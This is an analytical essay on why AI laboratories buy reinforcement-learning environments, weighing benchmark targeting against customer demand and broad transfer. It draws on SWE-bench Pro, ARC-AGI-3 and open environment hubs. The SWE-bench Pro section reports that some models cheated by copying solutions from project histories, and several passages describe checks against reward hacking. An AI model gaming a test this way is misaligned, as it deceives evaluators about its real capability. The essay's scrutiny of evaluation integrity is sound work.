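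Sutskever offered two possible explanations. One is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The other is that researchers who want good scores on release day "inadvertently" choose training that would help with the tests. Pretraining required little choice, because developers wanted all the text they could get, but reinforcement learning forces them to decide what a model should practise. Patel liked the idea that the researchers are the real reward hackers.

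This is a conjecture, and Sutskever presents it as one. His account of the laboratories' environment teams is secondhand ("from what I hear"), and he names no laboratory, test or purchase. He also has a stake, since his company has raised $3 billion to pursue its own approach. There may also be less to explain now, because Anthropic's sales have multiplied since then, and customers who keep paying presumably get useful work from the models.

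### The two programming students

Sutskever compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solving every problem and memorising every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both think the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are an extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and generate variations on them.

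The comparison is persuasive partly because of a selection effect. Someone who does very well after 100 hours of practice is probably more talented than someone who needed 10,000, and Sutskever himself says that the 100-hour student has "it". The extra 9,900 hours may not have harmed the other student. Extra practice has made a model narrower only if the model does worse at ordinary programming than a copy without that practice.

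Patel drew two possible lessons from Sutskever's account. A developer could buy more environments, so that training rewards good judgement about a codebase as well as contest skill. Or, without buying more, it could look for a training method that helps a model apply what it learns in one environment to others.

### Signs of benchmark targeting

Some environments resemble published tests. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments used to follow the format of SWE-bench Verified, a public test of bug fixing. Prime Intellect has offered bounties for new environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. A researcher at a newer developer thought the best people to make tasks are probably those who have created widely used benchmarks.

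The resemblance to SWE-bench might also have arisen without any attempt to target the benchmark, because code repositories with tests are a cheap source of gradable tasks. The same founder has seen coding environments move towards a programmer's full working setup, with GitHub, an issue tracker and a code editor. A laboratory that cared only about its SWE-bench score would have had no reason to pay for the fuller setup.

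Vendors have a commercial reason to publish their own benchmarks. In Halluminate's test from August 2026, seven frontier models carried out due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before acquiring a company. Practising deal professionals wrote the 88 tasks from anonymised private-equity transactions. The best model averaged 51%, and Shao reports that models left out required changes, chose the wrong method of analysis or relied on superseded information. Halluminate sells environments aimed at such gaps. Scale AI similarly released the coding test SWE-bench Pro and also works on environments.

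A low published score gives laboratories a reason to buy training from the vendor that published it. But an investment firm would also want the listed due diligence mistakes fixed before it paid for a model. An order that a laboratory placed with Halluminate to raise its score would therefore look the same as one it placed to attract investment firms as customers.

### How purchases for tests and for customers differ

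The two motives should lead laboratories to buy different things where tests and paid work differ. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass a repository's tests while some involve better engineering decisions. A laboratory that only wants a higher test score has no reason to pay for a grader that can tell them apart, but a customer who has to maintain the code will care about the difference. Hardly anyone would pay a model to solve abstract puzzle games, so a large order for such games would point to a benchmark. Orders for imitations of a test should also stop once models reach its ceiling or researchers find it faulty, while customers' needs continue.

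The available evidence about the market fits the customer explanation better than the benchmark one. Laboratories want environments for office work partly because that work has commercial value, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that task makers need to know how people use the tools. A $300,000 copy of Slack is also hard to explain as preparation for a benchmark, unless the benchmark requires the same fidelity.

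Benchmark targeting could explain a larger share of a small budget than of a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory targets 20 published tests and buys 2,000 tasks imitating each one, at $1,000 per task. It would spend $40 million. Benchmark targeting could therefore account for everything Anthropic was buying if Wing VC's estimate of tens of millions of dollars a year is right, but for only a small part of a $1 billion budget.

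Laboratories may often target benchmarks without buying anything. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its test of puzzle games, describes a cheap way to prepare for the foundation's earlier tests. A model invents similar puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. A laboratory can do this without a vendor.

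### What targeting assumes about transfer

Buying environments to raise a score makes sense only if general training wouldn't raise it as cheaply. Suppose a laboratory expects general training to lift its next model from 40% to 60% on some test, and expects adding tasks that imitate the test to bring it to 70%. Transfer would then supply 20 of the 30 points, but the other 10 could still be worth paying for, since coming first on a well-known test may be worth a great deal at a product launch. A laboratory that buys such tasks therefore assumes that transfer has some limit, but perhaps only a slight one.

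Sutskever's account also depends on a second limit, on transfer from the imitation tasks to ordinary work. If practice for a coding test improved a model's work on customers' code just as much, there would be no gap between its score and its usefulness to explain. He therefore combines the choice of environments with what he calls the inadequate generalisation of the models. A laboratory could accept the first limit without the second. It might train for a test because that is the quickest way to gain ten points, and expect the practice to help its customers too.

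Both motives also make sense only if there is some transfer. Training on imitations of a benchmark's tasks raises the score only if the model can apply what it learned to the real ones. Training for customers requires more transfer, because every company organises its Slack channels and spreadsheets differently. A laboratory wouldn't buy a copy of Slack for this purpose unless it expected practice there to help in a customer's own Slack. Heavy buying for customers is therefore evidence that laboratories expect at least narrow transfer.

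### The rise on SWE-bench Pro

A model's score can rise because the model has become more capable in general or because its developer trained it on similar tasks. It can also rise because the model has already seen the answers, or because the test rewards something other than the skill it is meant to measure. All of these may have contributed to the rapid progress on SWE-bench Pro.

Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro as a harder version of SWE-bench. According to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified has 500, all in Python. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro on 23 February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, because SWE-bench Verified was increasingly "contaminated", meaning that its contents had entered training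 data.

Frontier models' scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 to be broken, and a panel of software engineers judged 249 to be broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others let incomplete fixes pass.

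The final score looks suspiciously high given these flaws. The agents found lax tests in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. If a model could legitimately pass the tasks with lax tests but none of the other broken ones, the highest possible score would be about 77% by the agents' count and 75% by the engineers'. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed roughly 26 to 36 more tasks that should have been impossible. It may have guessed what the tests required from the surrounding code, or remembered the original programmers' solutions.

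However, the excess may not be real. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an independent audit, estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable, so an honest score could be as high as 76 to 85%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models cheated during the test by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

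OpenAI's audit doesn't cover what the models had trained on, but training on similar tasks was almost certainly common. SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from the histories of software projects, and so do the usual methods of making coding tasks. Laboratories would have wanted such training for their customers who program even if SWE-bench Pro had never existed, so the rise is poor evidence that they were targeting the benchmark. It is equally poor evidence of broad transfer, because the training tasks were so similar to the test.

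### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a better case study because its games have little commercial use. Each takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. At least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

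ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September, using the Standard harness, the plain software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way.

The scoring formula exaggerates some of this progress. To score a level, ARC Prize divides a typical successful person's number of actions by the model's and squares the result. A model that completes every level with twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. Cutting that to 1.26 times as many would raise its score to 63% without any new levels completed. Still, the launch models had completed almost no levels, since even a level finished at the limit of five times the human number of actions earns 4%.

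Scores also depend on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with no new training, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its private reasoning between moves and summarise old moves instead of losing them. Astra's score on the same games rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with similar features.

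Even 0.5% and 62.7% aren't perfectly comparable. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the testers reworded the instructions for Opus 4.8 and didn't retest six earlier models. They changed the wording because GPT and Gemini models had been replying with only moves, so the change probably matters little for Opus 4.6.

Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much the models practised on similar games. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Opus 5's training data and methods as undisclosed, and ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't discuss its training. Both companies have trained on earlier ARC tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that a version of o3 trained on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 75.7% on tasks that ARC Prize had kept back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 corrects an earlier report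 that the company had trained only on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The company had in fact used a reshuffled mixture that included the public test tasks, but its reported score came from tasks that weren't used in training.

These precedents make it plausible that someone prepared a model for ARC-AGI-3, but an opportunity to prepare doesn't guarantee a high score. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released after the public games appeared, scored 0.4%.

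### Private test sets

A private test set stops a model from memorising the answers, provided it stays private. In *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Lukas Donkers of the ARC-AGI-3 team told Push to Talk that if the benchmark's games leaked, laboratories could train on them.

Keeping test tasks private doesn't prevent a developer from training on imitations of the public ones, and enough imitations will cover the private tasks too if they are of the same kinds. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, assert that this has happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. When they tested Google's Gemini 3, its reasoning used the numbers that ARC assigns to colours, although their instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the numbers. They can't tell whether the preparation was deliberate or how much it raised the score.

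The foundation therefore made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. The 25 public games are easier and share few mechanics with the 110 private games. Practice on imitations of the public games should help much less with the private games, so Astra's 62.7% on private games is better evidence of transfer than the same score on public games would be. Even if OpenAI trained Astra on such imitations, the model must have applied what it learned to unfamiliar rules. But the private games have the same format as the public ones, so the result is weak evidence of transfer to office work.

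Results on the public games deserve more suspicion. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on them, but only as evidence about the public set. The researchers hid the benchmark's name and the games' real identifiers, yet a model that had been trained on a game might still recognise it from its appearance or behaviour.

### Tasks newer than the model

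A developer can't have trained a model on a task that didn't exist yet. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends. This is a single published win, and because the game is a sequel, the model could have learned a lot from material about the original.

A new version of an old test can also expose targeting, but only if the two versions are equally hard. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports a fall from 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1. Much of the fall may have other causes, because OpenAI changed o3 before releasing it and people take about ten times as long on an ARC-AGI-2 task as on an ARC-AGI-1 task.

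Comparing a new model's gain on a famous test with its gain on an obscure one is more informative. If both tests measure the same skill and are equally hard, and the model gains 40 points on the famous test but 10 on the obscure one, about 30 of the 40 points came from something particular to the famous test.

Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, allows a rough version of this comparison. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre.

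Gregory Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, objects that a failure on one unusual game may be isolated, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader but much smaller gains on Witness. The sizes of the gains are also hard to compare, because ARC Prize's squared scores magnify some improvements.

The scoring affects the models' relative positions less. Opus 5 scored about 30% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with about 20% for Anthropic's Fable models, but only tied with Fable 5 on Witness. This is modest evidence that part of its lead came from training suited to ARC-AGI-3, which Anthropic could have done on purpose or by accident.

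## Buying breadth in order to get broad transfer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says his company builds environments for many kinds of task so that the model will generalise to things it has never practised, rather than to teach it particular skills. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, Patel asked him why anyone would train models to use Slack if models that learn on the fly were about to arrive. Amodei answered that the goal, as in pretraining, is "not to teach the model every possible skill". If he is right, heavy spending on environments could show that a laboratory expects broad transfer.

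### From GPT-1 to GPT-2

Amodei's evidence comes from his time at OpenAI. The company's first GPT model learned from about a billion words of literary text, and getting better at predicting that text didn't help it much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Amodei says generalisation began with this wider sample. He remembers giving a model a list of houses with their sizes and prices, which it continued by performing a rough linear regression (fitting a line to data), although it had never seen the list before. He thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from mathematics competitions to code and now to many other tasks.

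His story mixes transfer with coverage. The web pages presumably included much of the kind of text GPT-1 had predicted badly, so GPT-2 could have improved on it just by training on it. The house prices are better evidence of transfer, but web pages are full of tables, and the model had probably seen similar lists. Patel had already suggested, in his November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that pretraining might not generalise especially well, and that its data might be so plentiful that a model gets thousands of hours of practice "for free". Sutskever replied that it is very hard to work out how a model relies on its pretraining data. If Patel is right, GPT-2 is a precedent for covering as much as possible, which someone pessimistic about transfer would also do.

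Amodei himself relies on coverage later in the interview. To explain why models may not need to learn on the job, he says that a pretrained model knows more than he does about samurai, baseball and electronic filters. The model has that knowledge because its training data included text about those subjects.

He also accepts that transfer may fall short. His one "fundamental uncertainty" about the long run is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He says that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from verifiable tasks to these, but gives no measurements. He can also imagine many of the skills learned on verifiable tasks carrying over without fully closing the gap between the two kinds of task.

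Amodei's answer deserves some weight because he has access to Anthropic's private results. But his company sells its models, so he would be unlikely to tell an interviewer that they learn only the tasks they are trained on. He also said he couldn't speak for other companies, so his answer doesn't explain why OpenAI bought hundreds of copied websites.

Even Anthropic probably has more than one reason for buying environments. In the same interview, Amodei names computer use as one of the things holding back deployment. He recalls that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months, but he wants the models to be more reliable still. Anthropic would therefore have reason to buy computer-use environments even if training on them improved no other skill.

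### Mechanize's "GPT-3 moment"

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, made a similar argument in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, eight months before Amodei's interview. Their argument starts with OpenAI's GPT-3. Before its release, developers pretrained a model on text, then trained it again for each task. GPT-3 often outperformed these specialised models after seeing only a few examples in its prompt.

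In June 2025, Barnett and colleagues thought that reinforcement learning developers were still training models on narrow tasks and getting skills that deteriorated rapidly elsewhere. They expected training across thousands of diverse environments to make transfer broad, producing models that could adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

They measure the amount of training by how long a person would take to do the same tasks. By their estimate, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, that is about six years of nonstop work. Writing GPT-3's training text at normal speed would take tens of thousands of years.

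The essay also estimates the task-time a larger run would need. R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A run a thousand times larger would be comparable to the pretraining of a frontier model. If the developer reused each task as often as DeepSeek did, it would need a thousand times as much task-time, or about 6,000 years. Barnett and colleagues put the order of magnitude at 10,000 years, which is roughly the human effort they estimate went into making Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V.

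This calculation shows how much task-time a very large training run could use, but not how much is needed for broad transfer. The result would be the same even if transfer stayed narrow. It also doesn't measure variety, since a developer could fill all 10,000 years with mathematics problems.

Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours. If each task takes a person ten hours, the developer would need 8.8 million tasks, which would cost between $1.8 billion and $17.5 billion at the usual current price of $200 to $2,000 each. If each task takes five minutes, the developer would need about a billion tasks, which would cost at least $200 billion.

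Barnett and colleagues therefore propose "replication training", in which a model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. The grader can check the model's program against the original, and existing software is abundant. They expect such tasks to teach careful reading, recovery from mistakes and persistence over long projects. But they admit that good tests still take a lot of engineering work, and they doubt that replication alone would transfer well enough to make models competent at management or at planning outside software, however many different programs the models copy.

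A call for thousands more environments suits Mechanize's business, though two months later the same founders were arguing for fewer, handmade tasks.

One of the three, Besiroglu, joined Google DeepMind in August 2026, and Google completed a deal for Mechanize's talent the following month, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). According to the headline, Google wants to fix its weakness in AI coding, so the deal is poor evidence that Google shares the founders' hopes for broad transfer.

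### When variety increases transfer

Amodei and Mechanize both hypothesize that the transfer ratio (a model's gain on an untrained task relative to its gain on the trained ones) rises as the variety of training tasks grows. The ratio might rise gradually, as Amodei seems to expect, or it might improve little until variety passes some threshold and then rise steeply, as the phrase "GPT-3 moment" suggests.

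The hypothesis depends on what counts as variety. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong et al., 2026) argues that a developer must vary not only the tasks a model is given but also the rules that determine how an environment responds to the model's actions. By that standard, 300 tasks in one copy of Slack provide little variety. Five different office programs may provide more variety than 1,500 code repositories, since the model uses much the same terminal commands in every repository. This is a position paper, so it sets out the view without proving it.

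The average gain is *g* × [*c* + *r*(1 − *c*)], where *g* is the gain on trained tasks, *c* is coverage and *r* is the transfer ratio. If *r* grows with variety, a new environment both adds to coverage and increases the gain on everything the laboratory hasn't covered, so someone who holds this hypothesis has reason to buy heavily.

In an invented case, *g* is 40 points, coverage is 10% and *r* is 0.25, so the average gain is 13 points. A laboratory is considering a batch of environments that would raise coverage to 12%. If *r* stayed at 0.25, the batch would add 0.6 points. If the batch's variety also raised *r* to 0.30, it would add about 2.4 points. A laboratory that expected the increase in *r* would therefore value the batch about four times as highly as one that didn't.

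This is why, in the earlier likelihood example, heavy buying was nearly as probable when variety broadens transfer as when transfer stays narrow. But the reason to buy fades once *r* stops growing. If *r* levelled off at 0.9, another two percentage points of coverage would add only 0.08 points.

The threshold version is hard to refute because, if a thousand environments produce little broad transfer, its defenders can always say that the threshold is ten thousand. The gradual version is easier to test because results on held-out tasks should improve at least a little each time the training mix is widened.

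### How far environments resemble web text

Pretraining and reinforcement learning get their variety in different ways. Sutskever's point that developers have to choose environments, but not pretraining text, counts against Amodei's analogy. Pretraining text is also what he called "very natural data", a record of what people think and do. Most of its writers had no interest in language models, and they produced material that no laboratory would have thought to order. That material may include the pages from which an early model learned to continue a list of house prices.

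A laboratory that orders environments gets only the variety that it or its vendors think of, such as another application or profession. It will probably miss some skills because nobody listed them, and it needs broad transfer most for those skills.

Environments also cost much more to use than text. Text needs no separate grader, because the next word in a document shows whether the model predicted it correctly. In an environment, the model may take thousands of actions before it gets a single score. Sutskever points out that long rollouts use a lot of compute and yield relatively little learning. A laboratory therefore has to be selective about environments in a way it never had to be about web pages.

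GPT-2 started from random weights, but reinforcement learning starts with a model already trained on much of the web. This difference favours Amodei's analogy. If environments mainly teach the model to use what it has already learned, it might need far fewer kinds of task to generalise than GPT-2 needed kinds of text.

Amodei calls treating the two kinds of training differently in this debate a "red herring". He says performance in both improves predictably with more training, and that Anthropic sees this across a wide variety of reinforcement learning tasks. But the published results he compares this with come from models both trained and scored on mathematics contests. Those scores would improve steadily even if nothing transferred to other work.

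### What a buyer of breadth would do differently

A laboratory that buys environments only to cover particular skills should choose the skills its customers will pay most for. If it wants broad transfer, it should also buy some environments with no commercial use, provided they are different enough to improve transfer elsewhere. For example, an environment that uses an obsolete operating system might be a better purchase than a tenth accounting package.

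Most of the known purchases are commercially useful. Kourabi and Patel list copies of Slack, Salesforce, Gmail and Microsoft OneDrive, all widely used at work, among the more complex environments on sale. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* names coding, cybersecurity, finance, law and biology as examples of fields where laboratories want their models to excel.

The newest simulations are very detailed, but they still depict office work. The vendor Turing invented a pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep, with salaries, performance reviews and office gossip, according to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, a summary of a report in The Atlantic. Another simulation is a wrongful-death lawsuit with more than 100 fictional documents. Former lawyers, bankers and consultants help build these scenarios. A laboratory that cared only about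 variety would probably spend less on these professions and more on unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

The concentration in code and office work isn't decisive, because every task needs a grader, which rules out many unusual kinds of work. One industry can also contain a lot of variety. Inc. Russia reports that Matt Streisfeld, a partner at the investment firm that led Halluminate's latest funding round, says finance offers complex work ranging from banking to consulting and accounting. He has a financial interest in Halluminate, but the point is reasonable. Surge AI even reports that training on office tasks improved one model's coding.

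Barber and Denain heard that mathematics transfers less well and that demand for it may be shrinking, which suggests that buyers care about transfer. A laboratory that wanted only coverage would have no reason to care how well mathematics transfers. If laboratories are buying less mathematics because it transfers poorly, that is evidence that they buy other environments partly for their wider benefits. But they may be buying less because they already have enough mathematics problems, or because few of their customers need them solved.

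One interviewee advised that tasks should be similar and draw on common skills. This is compatible with buying breadth, because varied practice can help with a new task only if the tasks have something in common. A model might learn to check totals in spreadsheets, invoices and contracts, then do the same in a tax return it has never seen. A sensible buyer would therefore look for different settings that require the same skills. The advice does count against buying many unrelated environments in the hope that general intelligence will emerge.

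Two developers have publicly described opposite priorities. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement (February 2026) attributes most of the model's post-training gains over the Qwen3 series to scaling up "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". It says the company emphasised difficulty and generalisability over specific metrics. Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026) instead advocates "fidelity over sheer count", with environments that target capabilities computer-use agents lack.

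Alibaba's description is close to Amodei's, but training on every conceivable task maximises coverage as well as variety. As evidence, Alibaba reports that the model's average rank on five tests of agents improved as it trained on more environments. Some of the new environments may have closely resembled the tests, so the improvement isn't necessarily due to broad transfer.

A laboratory that wants breadth should also stop buying environments in a domain once it has a representative sample, because its money will then add more variety elsewhere. Copied websites may fit this pattern, since laboratories buy each one once and reuse it for later models. Halluminate's chief executive expects to keep selling increasingly complex financial environments. This is consistent with buying for breadth, because longer financial tasks could teach new skills, such as keeping track of changing instructions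 over several days. Repeated orders for tasks of the same kind and length would contradict the breadth explanation if the model already did well on held-out tasks of that kind.

ChinaTalk says developers buy "countless environments" because reinforcement learning is often specific to one domain. It also says that when a model suddenly becomes able to use Slack or Google Docs, its developer has trained it on that application. That may well be true, but ChinaTalk doesn't compare such a model with one that practised only in other applications.

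If the breadth reading is right, each new skill should also require fewer new environments or tasks than the last. Suppose a laboratory needs 300 tasks to teach a model its first office program. To reach the same pass rate on the tenth program, it might need only 50 tasks if variety improves transfer, but it should still need about 300 if transfer stays narrow.

Total spending can't show whether each skill takes fewer tasks to teach. A laboratory that teaches ten skills with 300 tasks each in one year and 100 skills with 50 tasks each in the next buys 3,000 tasks and then 5,000. At a constant price per task, its spending rises by two-thirds, although each skill needs only a sixth as many tasks. An outsider would need to know how many tasks the laboratory used for each skill and what pass rate the model reached to detect the change, and no laboratory has published those figures for the environments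 it buys.

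## Open environment hubs and published tests of transfer

The laboratories that spend the most on environments don't publish how much training in them transfers to other work, but developers that are more open have published a good deal. Some release environments for free, so a laboratory that still pays for environments must want something the free ones lack. Others have trained a model in one set of environments and tested it in another, which is the most direct evidence about transfer that outsiders can check.

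### The Environments Hub

Prime Intellect, which rents out computing power and sells tools for training models, has run a free collection called the Environments Hub since August 2025. In the launch post, *Environments Hub* (2025), the company complained that start-ups were building environments only for a handful of large closed laboratories, and warned that open models would fall further behind if good environments stayed expensive.

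Prime Intellect's collection passed 400 environments within two months, according to the company's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025). Its *Introducing Lab* (2026) reports that by February the collection had passed 1,000 environments, from about 250 contributors. The company's home page, *Own Your Intelligence*, now puts the total at more than 2,500.

The company paid for some of this growth with bounties. It offered $100 to $500 for simple environments, which anyone could attempt, and $1,000 to more than $5,000 for harder ones, which it assigned to approved applicants. An applicant who rebuilt an established benchmark had to reproduce several models' known scores to be paid.

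Contributors package their work with verifiers, an open-source library described in *Environment Hub*, a page of Prime Intellect's documentation. A "taskset" loads the tasks. Each task combines a row of data (the prompt, any files and a reference answer) with code that sets up the task, supplies tools and computes the reward. The harness, the program through which the model acts, is separate from the taskset, so a developer can run the same tasks in Claude Code or in a simpler program. After each rollout, the library saves the messages, rewards and errors. For training, it also saves the probability the model gave to each token, which the algorithm needs to adjust the weights.

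Prime Intellect distributes each environment as a Python package that installs much like any other software library. Most need no container, which keeps them lightweight but limits how much of a real office they can imitate.

The count of 2,500 environments is a poor measure of how much practice the hub offers. Prime Intellect's own example of a training run uses an environment called "alphabet-sort" and caps the model's output at 512 tokens, a tiny exercise compared with a copy of Slack. The environments also vary in quality. When the hub had 400 of them, the company had reviewed about 80 of the implementations.

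By October 2025, Prime Intellect was itself training INTELLECT-3, a model with 106 billion weights, on community environments. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports leading results for a model of that size in mathematics, code, science and reasoning, but these scores don't show which environments produced them. Outside users completed more than 3,000 reinforcement learning runs on the company's platform during its private testing.

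The customers that Prime Intellect names mostly want specialist models. Ramp, a financial software company, trained a model with 35 billion weights to find information in spreadsheets, and Prime Intellect says it is 4% more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 at that job. NVIDIA worked with Prime Intellect on 2,500 business tasks to train one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, and the model's score on the public part of a business workflow test rose from 34.0% to 57.7%. Both results show that training helps with the kind of work the model was trained on, but neither shows a benefit for other kinds of work.

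Prime Intellect's business depends on limited transfer. In the February post, the company predicts that fitting models to each industry will be "a very arduous process". If general training carried over fully to Ramp's spreadsheets, Ramp would have much less reason to train its own model. Prime Intellect sells this training, so it has an interest in the prediction, but it also publicly promotes free environments and evidently doesn't expect them to make specialised training unnecessary.

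### OpenEnv and NeMo Gym

Meta and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, announced a similar project, OpenEnv, in October 2025. *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (Hugging Face, 2025) presents it as both a shared collection of environments and a common format for them. Every environment accepts the same few commands, so a developer can use the same environment with many training programs. One command starts a task, and another sends an action and returns the result.

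OpenEnv's maintainers still describe it as experimental, and the environments on its front page include a word game, Sudoku and a simulated judge. Its technical committee includes Mercor and Fleet, and its supporters include Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Halluminate, all of which sell environments or tasks. These companies benefit from a common format because it makes their paid products easier to install, and they can support an open standard without giving any of those products away.

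In NeMo Gym, NVIDIA publishes environments and data that it used to train its own models. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list 17 new training environments in the version that accompanied the Nemotron 3 Super model. The next version, which NVIDIA dates to 4 June 2026, added more than 70, though some of these are existing benchmarks. NVIDIA can give the environments away because it sells chips, which anyone who trains on them needs.

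According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Nemotron 3 Super Tops The Open-Source AI Model Chart*, Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super across 21 environment configurations with more than 1.2 million rollouts, an average of about 57,000 per configuration. Twenty-one is few compared with the hub's 2,500 environments, but a configuration can contain thousands of tasks.

The three collections also overlap, so adding up their totals would count many environments twice. NeMo Gym can load environments made for verifiers or OpenEnv, and Prime Intellect contributes its whole collection to NVIDIA's Nemotron project under open licences.

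### Why laboratories pay when free environments exist

If any varied collection of environments were enough to produce general skill, a laboratory could download a free one and stop buying. Continued purchases are therefore some evidence against this most optimistic view of transfer, but not strong evidence, because free environments differ from paid ones in several ways unrelated to transfer.

One difference between open environments and those laboratories buy is quality. A simple bounty pays $100 to $500 for a whole environment, while laboratories commonly pay $200 to $2,000 for a single task. The higher price covers experts, repeated checks for reward hacking, and tasks hard enough for the buyer's newest model. Free tasks may be too easy for a frontier model to learn from.

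Contamination is another problem. Many free environments are repackaged benchmarks. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown of Prime Intellect explains that environments and evaluations are essentially the same thing, so developers can use the same tasks for training or testing. But a laboratory that trains on a benchmark can no longer use it as a fair test. Public tasks may also be in a model's pretraining data, in which case the model may earn the reward by reproducing a memorized answer.

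A laboratory can download a free environment without telling anyone, so using one doesn't require giving up secrecy. But its competitors can download the same environment. And if the laboratory wants its model to practice something the model does badly, it can't ask a public community for help without revealing the weakness.

Private records help a developer find such weaknesses. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek builds tasks from failures that its employees report, from coding sessions by employees and outside partners, and from public GitHub repositories. It keeps the tasks from coding sessions that were highly complex or that the model handled poorly. Several agents then attempt each coding task while another looks for errors and ways to cheat the grader. DeepSeek repeats this audit when it reuses a task in a later run. A free hub can supply the public repositories, but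 not the record of where DeepSeek's model fails.

A laboratory that expected broad transfer from hard, clean and varied tasks would have all these reasons to keep paying for environments. The existence of free environments therefore does little to show which explanation of the spending is right, and experiments on transfer are more useful.

### Training in one environment at a time

Xi and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University, have no obvious commercial stake in whether training transfers. Their training of a small model in WebShop, a simulated online shop, was one of ten experiments. They used two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. For each version, they trained a separate copy in each of five environments, then tested every copy in all five.

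The environments besides WebShop are SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a game), ALFWorld (household chores described in text) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). Gains in the table are in percentage points. Each transfer ratio uses the average gain in the other four environments.

| Trained on | Gain there, 7B model | Average gain elsewhere, 7B model | Ratio, 7B model | Ratio, 3B model |
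|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.9 | 4.8 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| SearchQA | 14.9 | 5.9 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| TextCraft | 47.3 | 6.7 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| ALFWorld | 65.4 | 3.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| BabyAI | 21.8 | −3.2 | −0.15 | 0.06 |

Transfer was narrow for both models. Averaged over the five environments, the 7B model gained 41.5 points where it trained and 3.4 elsewhere, a ratio of 0.08. The 3B model gained 50.7 and 3.3, a ratio of 0.07.

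The averages include some large individual effects. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's score in WebShop by 18.5 points, more than it raised the score in SearchQA. Both environments involve searching. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping instruction into the search bar, while the trained one had learned to search for the important details. This fits Thorndike and Woodworth's idea of shared elements.

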